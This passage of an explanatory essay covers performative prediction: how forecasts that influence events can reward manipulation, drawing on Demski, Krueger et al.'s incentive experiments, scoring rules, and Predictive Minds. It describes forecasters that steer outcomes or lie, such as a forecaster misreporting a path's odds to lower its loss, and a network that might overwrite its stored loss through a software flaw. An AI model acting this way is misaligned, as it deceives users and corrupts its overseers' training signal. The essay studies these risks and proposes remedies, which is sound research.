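Reinforcement learning on live forecasts uses both parts. If the software treats the published number as an action, the policy gradient includes the number's full effect on the score, by either route. This app would move towards 95%. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any performative prediction problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement-learning problem, though they think doing so hides much of what makes the original problem tractable.

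Abram Demski explored the difference in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine built to make accurate predictions. An intern worries that the machine will choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, since stocks will rise if it predicts they will. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs towards what has already happened, so its forecasts could just as easily cycle as settle on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing events that their rivals fail to foresee. None of the characters has the full answer.

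Demski makes the mathematician's case more carefully in *Partial Agency*. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. The gradient from the first question counts against the worse answer. The gradient from the second strengthens the parts of the network that answered the easier question, whether or not they helped make it easier. Other parts can therefore benefit without being penalized for the worse answer, so training tends to remove the manipulation. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives an earlier action credit for helping later on.

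Demski calls these rough intuitions and allows an exception for a network that has developed its own internal optimiser, where one coherent structure might both incur the penalty and receive the benefit. In the comments, Wei Dai raised a different worry, that supervised training might produce a network with a goal concerning the number stored in the computer as its loss. If capable enough, such a network could output text that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the number. A reply called this possible but very surprising, because training tends to produce simpler goals. If such an exploit were available, though, the archive would not be the network's whole environment, and Hutter's condition would not hold.

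### Selection can find what the gradient misses

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested something close to the economist's worry about competition between strategies. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A developer may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing why it does.

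In their first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by continuing to make honest forecasts. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function was the same.

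In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so the agent should defect. Agents trained with the policy gradient alone did defect, but adding population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

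This happened even when agents were selected on the results of only one round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it starts from a better position and looks like the better learner. Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, can make a similar mistake without a population of agents. If each action followed both previous moves equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so its estimates can favor cooperation. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

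The researchers also simulated a news recommender. By design, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it benefits from changing its audience.

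To fix this, they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would face the effects of its actions. This brought the results of both simple tests back to nearly normal, except with some small populations, but it didn't work for the recommender.

### An effect, a pressure and a representation

These experiments help separate three easily confused claims: a model's outputs may affect its later data, training may select outputs because of that effect, and the network may internally represent what its outputs will cause.

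An effect can exist when nothing has selected for it. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk had been lower because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the forecast to treat them less aggressively would have made it false, though nothing in the training favoured that result. (The error is close to self-delusion, because the records reflect what the doctors knew.)

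Selection for an action's effects doesn't require the policy to represent those effects either. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the whole policy was one adjustable number that set the chance of defecting. It couldn't represent the next round, but selection still moved it towards cooperation because of cooperation's effect on that round.

A model can represent the effect of its outputs without using them to steer. A ferry app designed to publish accurate forecasts could use data on how walkers respond to solve $p = 0.3 + 0.6p$ and publish 75% on the first evening, without any retraining. An app designed to steer walkers could use the same data and publish 95%.

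The records are enough to detect the steering in the ferry example, because the app says 95% and the ferry sails 87% of the time. They wouldn't be enough in the bank example, where a forecaster would be perfectly calibrated whether it always said 90% or always said 10%. Someone who suspected the forecaster of favoring bank runs would have to examine how it chose between those two forecasts.

### Scoring a forecaster that has influence

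Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when it does, these rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this within a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found that if the outcome probabilities depend smoothly but otherwise randomly on the forecast, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it produces, leaving aside forecasts of 0% or 100%. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the two averaged 0.10.

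For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one. They proved that no proper scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. The two-outcome rules have to penalize an error near some probabilities exponentially more than the same error near others. A network trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

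Conditional forecasts can avoid this problem. The app could give the chance of a sailing if 20 walkers are waiting, and the chance if five are. Publishing these numbers changes how many walkers come, but it needn't change the chance of a sailing when a given number are waiting. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the event.

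A forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Suppose a walker wants to reach a hut before dark and asks for the chances on two paths. The true figures are 60% for the ridge and 5% for the valley. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the walker takes the ridge, and the forecaster's average log loss is 0.673. If it reports 1% for the ridge instead, the walker takes the valley and almost certainly fails. The false figure for the ridge is never tested, and the forecaster's average loss falls to 0.199.

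Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds the user's payoff to the score. If the forecaster earns one point when the walker arrives, and a tenth of its log loss is subtracted whether or not the walker arrives, the honest report averages 0.53 and the dishonest report 0.03. This works because the score now rewards the outcome itself, so the training objective is no longer only about prediction.

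The second remedy scores the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, leaving out the entropy. For the ferry, the developer could use two evenings with the same forecast. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 1 when the ferry sails and 0 when it doesn't, and the two evenings are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - y_1)(p - y_2)\big] = (p - f(p))^2.$$

This is zero at 75% and positive everywhere else, so making the ferry more regular brings no benefit by itself. In the bank example, it would still be zero at all three correct forecasts.

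Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses competition instead. Several forecasters give conditional forecasts for each option, and they are scored so that one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Hudson proves that this removes their incentive to influence which option the user takes. In experiments with a toy environment, training on the joint score made forecasts more accurate and improved decisions, and it could remove manipulation the forecasters had already learned. The economist in Demski's story feared competition between predictors, so how they compete evidently matters.

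### Predictors with a weak action loop

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce prediction error. When a prediction doesn't match what an animal senses, the animal can change its prediction or act to change the world. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies this theory to language models. It argues that a model's outputs are already actions, since people post them on web pages, carry out the plans in them, connect them to other software and pick up ideas from them.

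Kulveit and colleagues thought the models lacked a tight feedback loop between their outputs and later training. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of the previous model's outputs mostly didn't reach the training data. The researchers expected the loop to tighten in three ways. Model output on the web would enter the next model's pretraining data, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and models might eventually learn continuously from users' responses.

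Kulveit and colleagues predicted that this would make models more aware of themselves. If a person could see the world only through dozens of security cameras, knowing their hair colour would help them find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better. The researchers also predicted that models would start to change the world to match their own predictions, even if no developer tried to make them more like agents.

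The second prediction needs more than a closed loop. Retraining the ferry app on its own results closes the loop, but the app settles at 75%. To reach 95%, the training has to credit forecasts for their effects, or somebody has to run several versions and keep the one with the best record. Developers do compare versions before choosing which model to release, so Krueger and colleagues' results are a reason to take the prediction seriously. But those results come from very small learners, and none of the studies here has shown a language model steering events to make its text easier to predict.

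Some of this account has become outdated since 2023. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that a deployed model does not distinguish its outputs from its inputs, and compared it to a person who can't tell their own movements from outside influences. But experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that large chat models respond differently to their own writing. Training also now includes many more actions whose results the model sees, because developers train agents on long tasks with tools.

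Training in that tighter loop mostly uses a different reward from the one active inference describes. A coding agent is rewarded when the tests pass, whether or not it predicted that they would. Its training selects for the effects on the world that the developer chose to reward.

Ye and colleagues' forecaster, which is rewarded for accuracy, is closer to the 2023 picture. Because the events it trains on are over, it can improve its score only by finding and using information better. If a developer trained it on events still to come and published its forecasts beforehand, and people acted on those forecasts, the same reward could also favour forecasts that make the events easier to predict.
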